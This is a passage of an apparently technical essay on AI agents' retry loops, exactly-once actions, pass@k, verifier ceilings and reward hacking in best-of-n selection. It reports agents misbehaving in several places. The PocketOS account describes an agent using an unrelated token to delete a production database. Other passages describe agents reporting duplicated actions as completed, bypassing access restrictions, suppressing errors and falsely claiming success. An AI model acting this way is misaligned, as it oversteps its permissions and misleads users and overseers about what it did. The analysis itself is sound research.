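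As long as an in-flight request can take arbitrarily long, no policy that relies on checking can guarantee both that the email goes out and that it goes out only once. More reasoning doesn't help, because nothing the agent can read shows whether the request was lost. The agent can give up the first guarantee by refusing to resend and reporting that it doesn't know whether the email went out, but if the request was lost, the customer gets no email.

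The proof also shows two ways to avoid the problem. The first requires a known limit, *Δ*, on how long a request can stay in flight. The agent can then wait *Δ* + *λ*, check once, and trust the result, but Li notes that few real services publish such a limit. The second is to use an idempotency key, which makes repeating the request harmless.

The second proposition is that keys are enough to make an action happen exactly once. Suppose a service carries out the request for each key at most once, answers repeats with the original result, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. An agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply. Every copy has the same key, including any still in flight or duplicated by the network, so the action happens at most once. The agent keeps resending until the service confirms the action, so it happens at least once. The proof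 assumes that the service eventually answers and keeps the key until then.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li tested both solutions on four models. In the waiting policies, the harness blocked any repeat of a timed-out request until an assumed limit plus the record's lag had passed, then checked the record. The request always took effect after 90 seconds in half of the comparison, while the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours in the other half. Times are simulated minutes per episode.

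| Policy | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Time | Exactly-once success, variable delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

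When the delay is short, having the harness wait longer than the delay works very well, slightly better than keys did. With the variable delay, waiting is slow and still misses some requests, because even an hour covers only 82 percent of cases. Li also ran an idealised policy that knew when each in-flight request would take effect and waited exactly that long. It reached 99 percent but took 19.5 minutes per episode. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed waiting time will miss requests that take longer.

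Letting agents attach a key to every write cut the duplicate rate in faulty episodes from 28 to 4 percent. Agents attached one in 98 percent of those episodes without being told to. The rate fell from 61 to 9 percent for in-flight requests and from 74 to 7 percent for double delivery. The remaining failures occurred when a key was missing or changed. Agents retried an in-flight request with its original key 432 times, and none of those retries created a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first request had no key, and 68 percent of those retries created a duplicate. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. The first request must therefore carry a key, before the agent knows that anything will go wrong, and any retry has to reuse it. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended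 action and overwrite whatever the model supplies.

Keys work only if the service accepts them. In LIMBO's normal set-up, which follows common industry practice, only two of the eleven operations that needed a key accepted one. With keys on only those two, even an idealised client that could see every in-flight request reached only 87 percent exactly-once success, because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice.

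### Retries that the model doesn't see

Many software libraries automatically resend failed requests, and the agent's model receives only the final reply. When Li added a typical version of this feature, which resent requests up to three times after a timeout or server error, exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 percent. If the payment company has made a charge but its reply gets lost, the library charges the customer again before the model can check, so the frontier models' tendency to check before retrying doesn't help.

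Safeguards in the harness can also backfire. Li's protective layer told the model that it would check the records before allowing any repeat. This led GPT-6 Sol to rely on the check, which couldn't detect in-flight requests either, and to escalate in only 3 percent of in-flight episodes, down from 12. The model's duplicates on those requests rose from 50 to 71 percent. With the same models, three commercial harnesses produced duplicates at nearly the same rates as Li's simple one.

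Agents rarely noticed that they had duplicated an action. In 90 percent of the episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80 percent, it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a reader of the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge. Wang, Alam and colleagues similarly found that, in their rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A retry loop that stops when the agent judges the task complete can therefore leave the damage in place.

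### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known deployed case occurred on April 24, 2026, when the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried another approach and deleted PocketOS's production database. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volume deletions. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the live data in nine seconds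 without asking for confirmation.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces Crane's April 27 message announcing the recovery.

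Crane and Railway disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, and that it kept backups in the same volume as the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, although the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the company also kept disaster backups at another site. Both sides agree that the agent found a powerful token on the user's machine and that the deletion ran immediately.

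According to Abdelwahab, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. An agent in a retry loop that switched from the dashboard to the API could therefore lose the chance to undo its action without any warning. Railway has since given both routes the same delay.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models produce such confessions from patterns in text, so this one may not describe how the agent actually made the decision. If it is accurate, the agent chose its action based on a predicted outcome, and the prediction was wrong. Checking what the volume contained or asking Crane could have exposed the mistake before the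 prediction was tested on the live system.

The accumulation formula fits this case badly. The credential error did no harm, and neither would repeating the same failed request. The risk jumped when the agent changed its approach. Wang, Alam and colleagues have some evidence on how agents choose a new approach. They took the rebuilt incidents that each model repeated most often and added a safe way to finish the task. Harm still occurred in 67 to 100 percent of sessions, depending on the model, so a safe alternative apparently helps little if the agent has to find it. When the task description named the safe way, harm fell to between 17 and 60 percent.

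### How common such incidents are

Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University also produced the most useful count from outside the AI companies. They searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and checked the reports against more detailed sources where they could. They found 199 incidents in which an action chosen by an agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, with 63 in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Many were demonstrations by security researchers or events in companies' own tests, but 72 caused harm in real use. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72, and 32 of the 72 were data losses.

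The researchers classify only two of the 199 incidents as "failure escalation", their term for cases in which an agent's recovery from an error grows into the harm. The count doesn't measure how many incidents began with a failed attempt, because the researchers assign each incident a single cause, the one closest to the agent's harmful decision. The deletion of a wrong database therefore counts as "wrong target" even if the agent was trying to get past an error at the time. A case like PocketOS could easily be classified this way.

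Al Hasan and Biswas, at Case Western Reserve University, started from 16,586 problem reports on the software site GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents, 326 of high or critical severity. In 134 cases an agent permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation, and in 100 it bypassed an access restriction. More than 65 percent of the failures happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration, where agents often run something, get an error and try again. Agents that couldn't finish often changed the environment, suppressed the error or claimed success when they should have stopped. One agent read a local file to get past a connection error and sent production passwords or keys to an outside service's logs, which is similar to what happened at PocketOS.

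Other collections have narrower or less independent sources. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 207 cases of agents damaging or leaking files, but it mixes real incidents with deliberate exploits. Of these cases, 39 percent involved deletion and 42 percent reached beyond the project the agent was working on. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of those, 18 come from METR's own evaluations and 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models.

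*q* cannot be estimated from these collections, because nobody knows how many attempts agents made without incident. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than a duplicate email, and most users in Li's duplicate episodes would have been told the task was complete. The rise in reported incidents from 2025 to 2026 may mean only that more people were using agents.

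## Pass@k and execution feedback

Benchmarks, unlike collections of incidents, record every attempt, but researchers run them where a failure can't hurt anyone. Much of the evidence that extra attempts help comes from pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A pass@k score doesn't account for the consequences of failed attempts.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* requires the agent's true success rate on a task, *p*, which is unknown. Researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs, and a single run per task gives an unreliable estimate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked.

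The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early code-writing model whose name OpenAI later reused for its agent. The researchers wrote 164 short Python problems, called HumanEval, and had the model generate *n* = 200 programs for each. They ran every program against the problem's unit tests and counted the number that passed, *c*. For each problem, the estimate is

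pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure for work such as customer service, called pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. It is estimated for each task as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes.

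Suppose the refund agent handles the same duplicate charge ten times in a sandbox and gets it right three times. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 contain no success, 21 contain exactly one, and 3 contain two. Pass@2 is therefore 24/45, or 53 percent, and pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7 percent. Putting *p* = 3/10 into the simple formula for pass@k gives 51 percent for two attempts. For five attempts, the simple formula gives 83 percent and the estimator gives 92 percent. Chen and colleagues showed that the simple formula is biased when *p* is itself an estimate.

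Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that deal with customers. If two customers each have a duplicate charge, pass^2 is the chance that both get the right refund. In τ-bench's simulated shop, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, but these results show how misleading an average can be. With a 61 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent, so it must have handled some tasks very reliably and others much less so.

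### What pass@k assumes

Someone who needs a task done benefits from a high pass@k only if failed attempts have no consequences, every attempt starts from the same state, and there is a reliable way to identify the successful attempt.

Live attempts violate the first two assumptions. If the refund agent refunds both charges and then produces the correct request on its second try, the benchmark counts a success for pass@2, but the shop has already sent the customer $80. The estimate of 53 percent also assumed that both attempts began with two charges, but the second begins with none.

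*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to recover records from a damaged log file that held recent changes to a database. On its first attempt, the agent opened the database before making a backup, which deleted the log. It spent the rest of the run trying to recover data that no longer existed. The harness then added an instruction to back up the files first, and the next attempt passed. The retry could succeed because each attempt ran in a fresh sandbox, with the log file back in place. If the agent had made the same mistake with a company's only copy, retrying would not have recovered the records.

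Even sandboxes don't always give attempts the same conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the fewest computing resources.

The assumption about recognising success can fail in a sandbox as well as in a live system. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that already knows the unit tests and can pick the best program. One version of their model solved 37.7 percent of the problems with a single program. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5 percent of the problems. When the researchers instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, without running any tests, they solved 44.5 percent, so most of the gain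 from 100 programs depended on having the tests.

### More attempts with and without tests

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, changes with the number of samples. Coverage is the same as pass@k when the problems have tests. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. On a set of competitive programming problems, a very small model's coverage rose from 0.02 percent with one sample to 7.1 percent with 10,000.

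For many models and tasks, coverage after *k* samples was close to exp(*ak*^*b*), with *a* and *b* fitted to the results, but the formula matched some formal mathematics results poorly. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five DeepSeek attempts per bug solved 29.6 percent of the bugs for a total of $10.80, while single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51.

Sampling doesn't help if the model has no chance of success. One family of models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Current models are strong enough that Anthropic treats zero successes in many attempts, such as 100, as a sign that the task is probably broken.

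Coverage also grew on tasks with no reliable way to pick out the right answer, but the accuracy of the selected answers barely improved. On mathematics word problems, Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.4 percent with 10,000. When they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

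Newer agents show the same pattern. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a single attempt succeeds about 70 percent of the time. When the model chose among its own attempts without test results, it scored 74.7 percent with five attempts and 73.6 percent with ten. When the attempt was selected using the benchmark's tests, the scores were 84.8 and 88.7 percent. Doubling the number of attempts helped only when the tests were available.

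*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a broader set of tasks covering search, coding, reasoning and customer service. Going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by about half on average. When the agents chose among their own attempts, their success rate lagged behind pass@k and sometimes fell as the number of attempts grew. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally did no better than letting each model judge its own work.

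### Resampling and repair

In *independent resampling*, each attempt starts from scratch, while in *sequential repair* the model reads about its last attempt before making the next. It usually sees *execution feedback*, which is information from running the attempt, such as an error message or a test result. Independent resampling isn't possible in a live system once an attempt has changed something that matters, so a live retry loop is a form of sequential repair in which the agent may also have to deal with damage from earlier attempts.

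The idea of repair goes back to 2023, when Self-Debug gave models the results of running their programs and asked them to fix the bugs, and Reflexion had agents write down lessons from one attempt for use in the next. In an early study recounted in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), repair helped GPT-4 substantially, but weaker models often failed to improve or got worse. Arimbur tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, and repair helped all of them, including one with only 8 billion parameters.

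Whether repair beats resampling seems to depend heavily on the feedback. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave both methods five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, first without test results and then with them. For repair, the model read a summary of the previous run and any available test result. Without test results, the model chose one of its independent attempts for resampling, while repair kept the last attempt. For the runs with test results, the figures below are the share of tasks that at least one of the five attempts solved.

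| Model | Resampling, no tests | Repair, no tests | Resampling, with tests | Repair, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.9% | 61.8% | 74.1% | 77.6% |

Without test results, repair did worse than resampling for all three models, and GPT-5.4 with repair scored slightly below the 75.3 percent it reached with a single attempt. A model that misjudges its own work can break a solution that was already correct. With test results, repair solved more tasks than resampling, although the advantage for Claude Opus 4.6 was only about five tasks out of 89. Resampling leads on the paper's pass@1 score, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the paper gives resampling the same figures for pass@1 and pass@5.

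These conditions were about as favourable to repair as possible. The tests that provided the feedback also graded the final result, so an attempt that passed them was correct by definition. Every attempt ran in a fresh sandbox, so the agent learned about its earlier mistakes without having to undo their effects.

Arimbur compared the two methods on HumanEval, again with five attempts each. Repair solved more problems with two of the four models, resampling solved more with the smallest, and the methods tied on the remaining model. The largest difference was 3.6 percentage points, or about six problems. Arimbur used temperature 0 for repair and 0.8 for resampling, which may explain some of the differences.

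Arimbur also concludes that repair uses fewer tokens than resampling, but this probably overstates the difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model used 112,000 tokens for repair and 231,000 for resampling. However, repair stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas resampling always produced five programs. Arimbur's counts imply 236 attempts with repair and 820 with resampling, or about 475 tokens per attempt with repair and 280 with resampling. If tests are available, resampling can also stop at the first success, and repair might then use more tokens.

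Some errors are much easier to repair than others. On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed about 77 percent of the programs that failed because of an undefined name and 66 percent of those with invalid syntax. They fixed only about 45 percent of the programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, for which the error message gave little information about the cause. Similarly, the refund agent can see what to change when the error is "Missing email address", but if it mistakenly refunds both charges, the payment company may reply "accepted" to each.

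Other comparisons favour resampling. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Independent samples consistently beat sequential ones, even when the model saw the errors from running its program. For Gemini, the advantage was largest on hard problems. One plausible reason is that a model repairing its own program tends to keep the same basic approach, even if that approach is wrong. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system for writing formally verified programs, found that the best balance between longer runs and more independent attempts depended on the total budget, and possibly on the model's training.

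Running code can even distract agents. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that bug-fixing agents fixed about the same share of bugs, at a significantly lower cost, when their code execution was restricted. Execution helped agents confirm a correct idea, but it also led some into unproductive loops or away from the right fix.

Li, Ming and colleagues found a related problem in long runs when they made agents keep working until their text reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and agents failed some tasks in long runs that they had solved in shorter ones. Part of this was chance, since each run started afresh, but the researchers also saw the accumulated history interfere with answers that had been right. Feedback from GPT-5 raised scores but did not remove the plateau.

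### The ceiling set by false positives

So far, passing the tests has counted as success, but tests can accept a wrong attempt. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *p*. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability *t*, its true-positive rate, and a wrong one with probability *f*, its false-positive rate. Then a share *pt* of all attempts are correct and accepted, while a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted attempt is correct is therefore

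*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* = 0.5, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, this is 0.45/0.55, or about 82 percent. Suppose the harness draws independent attempts until the verifier accepts one or the harness reaches a limit.

| Maximum attempts | Accepts a correct one | Accepts a wrong one | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| No limit | 82% | 18% | 0% |

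Extra attempts make it less likely that the verifier rejects all of them, but the chance that an accepted attempt is correct stays at 9 in 11. Pass@5 in this example is 97 percent, which is how often the harness would accept a correct attempt within five tries if the verifier never made a mistake.

A better verifier raises the ceiling. Reducing *f* from 0.2 to 0.02 brings it to 98 percent. If *f* is zero, as with a sound proof checker, there is no ceiling, even if the verifier rejects many correct attempts, because the harness can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct one. With the same tests, a better model also raises the ceiling, and a harder task lowers it. At *p* = 0.1, only one accepted attempt in three is correct.

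The calculation uses the same *f* for every wrong attempt, but real tests may accept some mistakes more often than others. If a shop's tests check only that each refund is under $100, they will accept every double refund of two $40 charges. If that is the agent's usual mistake, *f* is close to 1.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, identified this ceiling and measured it for code. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct using HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for the same problems. For example, one problem required a program to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted every number to an integer, changing 2.5 to 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers, but failed when HumanEval+ added decimals.

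Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. This makes the results in *Large Language Monkeys* less convincing, since that study also counted programs as correct when they passed the available tests. When a weak model appears to catch up through repeated sampling, some of the gain may come from incorrect programs that pass the tests. Much of the effect came from the problems that had the weakest tests, so it should shrink as tests improve.

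Newer benchmarks have faulty tasks too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests. Such a mismatch can make a verifier reject good work or accept bad work. Outside benchmarks, developers often have no human-written tests for a new task and may have to generate tests with a model. Stroebl and colleagues left open how much this would change their results but warned that generated tests could widen the gap between models.

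### How many attempts are worth making

Suppose a correct result is worth 1, an accepted wrong result is worth −*R*, and compute use doesn't matter. In the example with the 9/11 ceiling, an accepted attempt is then worth (9 − 2*R*)/11 on average. The harness should keep sampling until the verifier accepts an attempt if *R* is below 4.5, and shouldn't try at all if *R* is above 4.5. On a single task with fixed rates, there is never a reason to stop after a set number of rejected attempts, such as three.

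Stroebl and colleagues found a reason to limit the number of attempts when tasks differ in difficulty. They generated 200 programs per HumanEval problem with each model and tried false-positive penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the benefit of a correct program. An attempt that found nothing acceptable scored zero. The best maximum number of attempts was often below 10, and at a penalty of 4 it was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. Some models had a much higher best maximum when the penalty was low, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

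The optimum is low because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The researchers illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58 percent of tasks are easy and have an 87 percent success rate, and 42 percent are hard and have a 13 percent success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula above, an accepted program is correct 96 percent of the time on an easy task but only 37 percent of the time on a hard one.

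The chance that the task is hard rises from 42 percent to 83 percent after one rejection and 97 percent after two. If the harm from a false positive equals the value of a correct program, a second attempt is still worthwhile, but a third is more likely to produce a false positive than a correct program, so the harness should give up after two rejections. If the harm is twice that value, the harness should make only one attempt, and if it is more than about five times that value, it should make none.

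Stroebl and colleagues didn't measure how much harm false positives do in practice, and the models they tested are now old. Nearly all of HumanEval would be easy for a current model, so the same tests would let through fewer wrong solutions. The optimal numbers therefore don't apply to today's agents, but the effect of a rejection still does whenever an agent's tasks vary in difficulty. For the shop, a correct refund by the agent might save an employee five minutes, while a wrong one that passes the checks costs $40 and perhaps angers a customer. Because the loss is so many times larger than the benefit, an agent with Llama 3.1 8B's rates shouldn't issue refunds at all.

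## Choosing by a verifier's prediction before acting

The refund agent's harness can use best-of-n, where a verifier scores several draft refund requests and the harness sends only the top one, instead of sending several to find the right one. The verifier is often *learned*, meaning it is a model trained to predict whether an attempt will succeed.

### Scoring the drafts

Suppose the harness samples four drafts and the verifier scores them as follows.

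| Draft | Score |
|---|---|
| Refund charge 1183 and email the customer that $40 is coming | 0.92 |
| Refund charge 1183 and email the customer that $80 is coming | 0.88 |
| Refund both charges and email the customer that $80 is coming | 0.35 |
| Refund nothing and email an apology | 0.10 |

The harness carries out the highest-scoring draft and deletes the other three. The correct draft scored highest by only 0.04, so with a slightly different error in the scores, the harness would have sent the customer a false promise.

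Many verifiers for agents are language models that read the task and the attempt and then predict a single word, YES for a correct attempt or NO for a wrong one. The harness turns the two probabilities into a score:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) collected coding agents' attempts, ran tests to label each a success or a failure, and trained such a verifier to predict the label. A shop would likewise need records of refunds that went right and refunds that went wrong.

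Scoring whole drafts in advance works only if the later steps don't depend on the results of the earlier ones. If the email has to quote a reference number from the payment company, the harness must send the refund before it can score drafts of the email.

When a harness accepts any attempt that passes, the verifier's false positives limit the accuracy it can reach. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours those that the verifier overrates.

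### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem for analysts who rank projects by estimated value. In their example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect the true value to fall short by 0.85.

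Real candidates differ in quality, so the highest score reflects both the candidate's quality and the verifier's error. Suppose each candidate's true value *V* and the verifier's error *E* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score is *S* = *V* + *E*, the variances add, and *S* has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of 10 scores averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18.

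Since *V* and *E* have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any score on average. The winning draft is therefore worth about 1.09, and the other 1.09 of its score is error.

| Candidates | Average top score | Average true value of that candidate | True value if the verifier made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
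| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection still helps, even with a verifier this noisy. A draft picked at random is worth 0 on average, while the highest-scoring of 10 is worth 1.09. Correcting for the curse wouldn't change the choice, because halving every score leaves the same draft on top.

The correction matters when the harness decides whether to act at all. If drafts worth less than 1.5 should go to an employee, a draft that scores 2.18 should go to one, because its expected value is only 1.09 even though its score is above the threshold. The correction can also change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. A draft that scores 2.2 with an error standard deviation of 2 has an expected value of only 0.44, while one that scores 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.2. A verifier is likely to be noisiest on unusual drafts, so their high scores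 deserve more scepticism than the same scores for routine drafts.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of the paper's numbers in 2007.

### The same curse in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026) give a general formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They study systems in which a model rewrites its own instructions, a harness scores each version on a small set of tasks, and the best new version replaces the current one if it scores higher. The scoring errors come from chance in a small test set rather than from a learned verifier, but they affect selection in the same way.

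Let the candidates' true gains have standard deviation *s* and their individual measurement errors standard deviation *e*. Write σ² = *s*² + *e*² for the variance of the scores and *h* = *s*²/σ² for the share of it that reflects real differences. If κ is the average highest value among *n* standard normal draws, the winner's score overstates its true gain by an average of

(1 − *h*) × σ × κ

With *s* = *e* = 1 and *n* = 10, this is ½ × 1.41 × 1.54, or 1.09 again. The model also includes an error that all candidates share, such as one caused by an unusually easy set of tasks. A shared error can't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero on a fresh set of tasks.

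If the candidates don't really differ, *h* is zero and the winner's apparent advantage is entirely luck. Hu and Tang show that if the proposed changes are also harmful on average, a loop can then get steadily worse while every accepted change looks like an improvement.

In a pre-registered study with small Qwen models, loops that scored each version on 16 tasks ended with scores that overstated their accuracy on 600 other tasks by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 tasks, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts, on sorting bank customers' queries. With 16 validation tasks, the reported gain was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

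Requiring a positive score before accepting a change can increase the bias. Suppose a single proposed change would make the system worse by *e*. The harness accepts it only if the score overestimates the change by more than *e*. In those cases the overestimate averages 1.53*e*, so the accepted change looks like an improvement of about 0.5*e*. A harness that executes any refund scoring above a threshold runs the same risk, even with only one draft.

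Scoring the starting and final versions on 64 tasks not used for selection removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang also tried stricter acceptance rules, but these did not produce better final versions than keeping whichever version scored highest.

### When more candidates start to hurt

In the normal example, the chosen draft's true value rises with every extra candidate, so overestimation alone doesn't make a longer search harmful. But more candidates can lead to a worse choice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) demonstrated this with *reward models*, which are verifiers trained to predict which answers people prefer. One large reward model stood in for people. As selection on a smaller model's score grew stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

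*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines reward hacking. It occurs when increasing a parameter, such as the number of candidates, past some threshold makes the average true reward lower than it was at the threshold, even though the verifier's score keeps rising.

According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the reversal depends on how widely the scores vary. Correct answers score higher on average, which helps when there are few candidates. But if wrong answers' scores vary more, the highest scores among many candidates belong mostly to wrong answers. The paper derives the number of candidates at which the two effects balance.

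For example, suppose half of all drafts are correct. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct drafts, and an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong drafts. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a draft with a particular score is correct.

| Candidates | Typical top score (median) | Chance that a draft with this score is correct |
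|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 69% |
| about 90 | 3.5 | 50% |
| about 3,000 | 5.0 | 12% |

Above 1.8, a higher score is evidence against a draft. This might happen if the verifier scores ordinary refunds sensibly but gives far too high a score to a few strange ones that were not in its training data.

Shum and colleagues found signs of this in software repair. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally chose better as the number of candidates grew to 32, but some trained on fewer than 5,000 chose worse. The researchers suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data, and that one mistaken high score is enough to make the verifier choose the wrong attempt. They also tested the older SWE-Gym verifier on attempts by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max. Its choice among 32 attempts was correct for 65.4 percent of problems, slightly below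 the 67.0 percent that the model solved with a single attempt.

The problem also affects robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into movements. It found that as the pool of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured movements whose predicted scores were too high. In the same study, *soft* best-of-n, which picks at random among the candidates but gives high scorers a better chance, helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task performance under every type of verifier error. Combining several reward models also reduces the problem without eliminating it, according to earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

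To find the turning point, a developer needs a set of attempts with known outcomes, including some of the rare, highly rated failures that cause it. The verifier's scores don't reveal the turning point because they keep rising past it.

### Running tests or asking a model

Software repair allows a direct comparison between verifiers that run code and verifiers that don't. An agent receives a bug report and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The harness has to choose one patch without access to the official tests that will grade it.

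In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) collected 26 patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Their agent, which used an open 32-billion-parameter model, solved 34.4 percent of the problems with a single attempt. For one verifier, they trained a second agent to write new tests for each bug. They kept the patches that did best on the software's existing tests and ranked them by how many of the new tests they passed. The other verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model that read each attempt and gave a YES/NO score without running anything.

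| Method of choosing among 26 patches | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Running tests | 43.7% |
| Model's score | 42.8% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |
| Always picking a correct patch if there is one | 64.4% |

These figures are a comparison of selection methods, and newer agents score much higher. The open model MiniMax-M2.5 later solved 80.2 percent of the same benchmark with one attempt per task.

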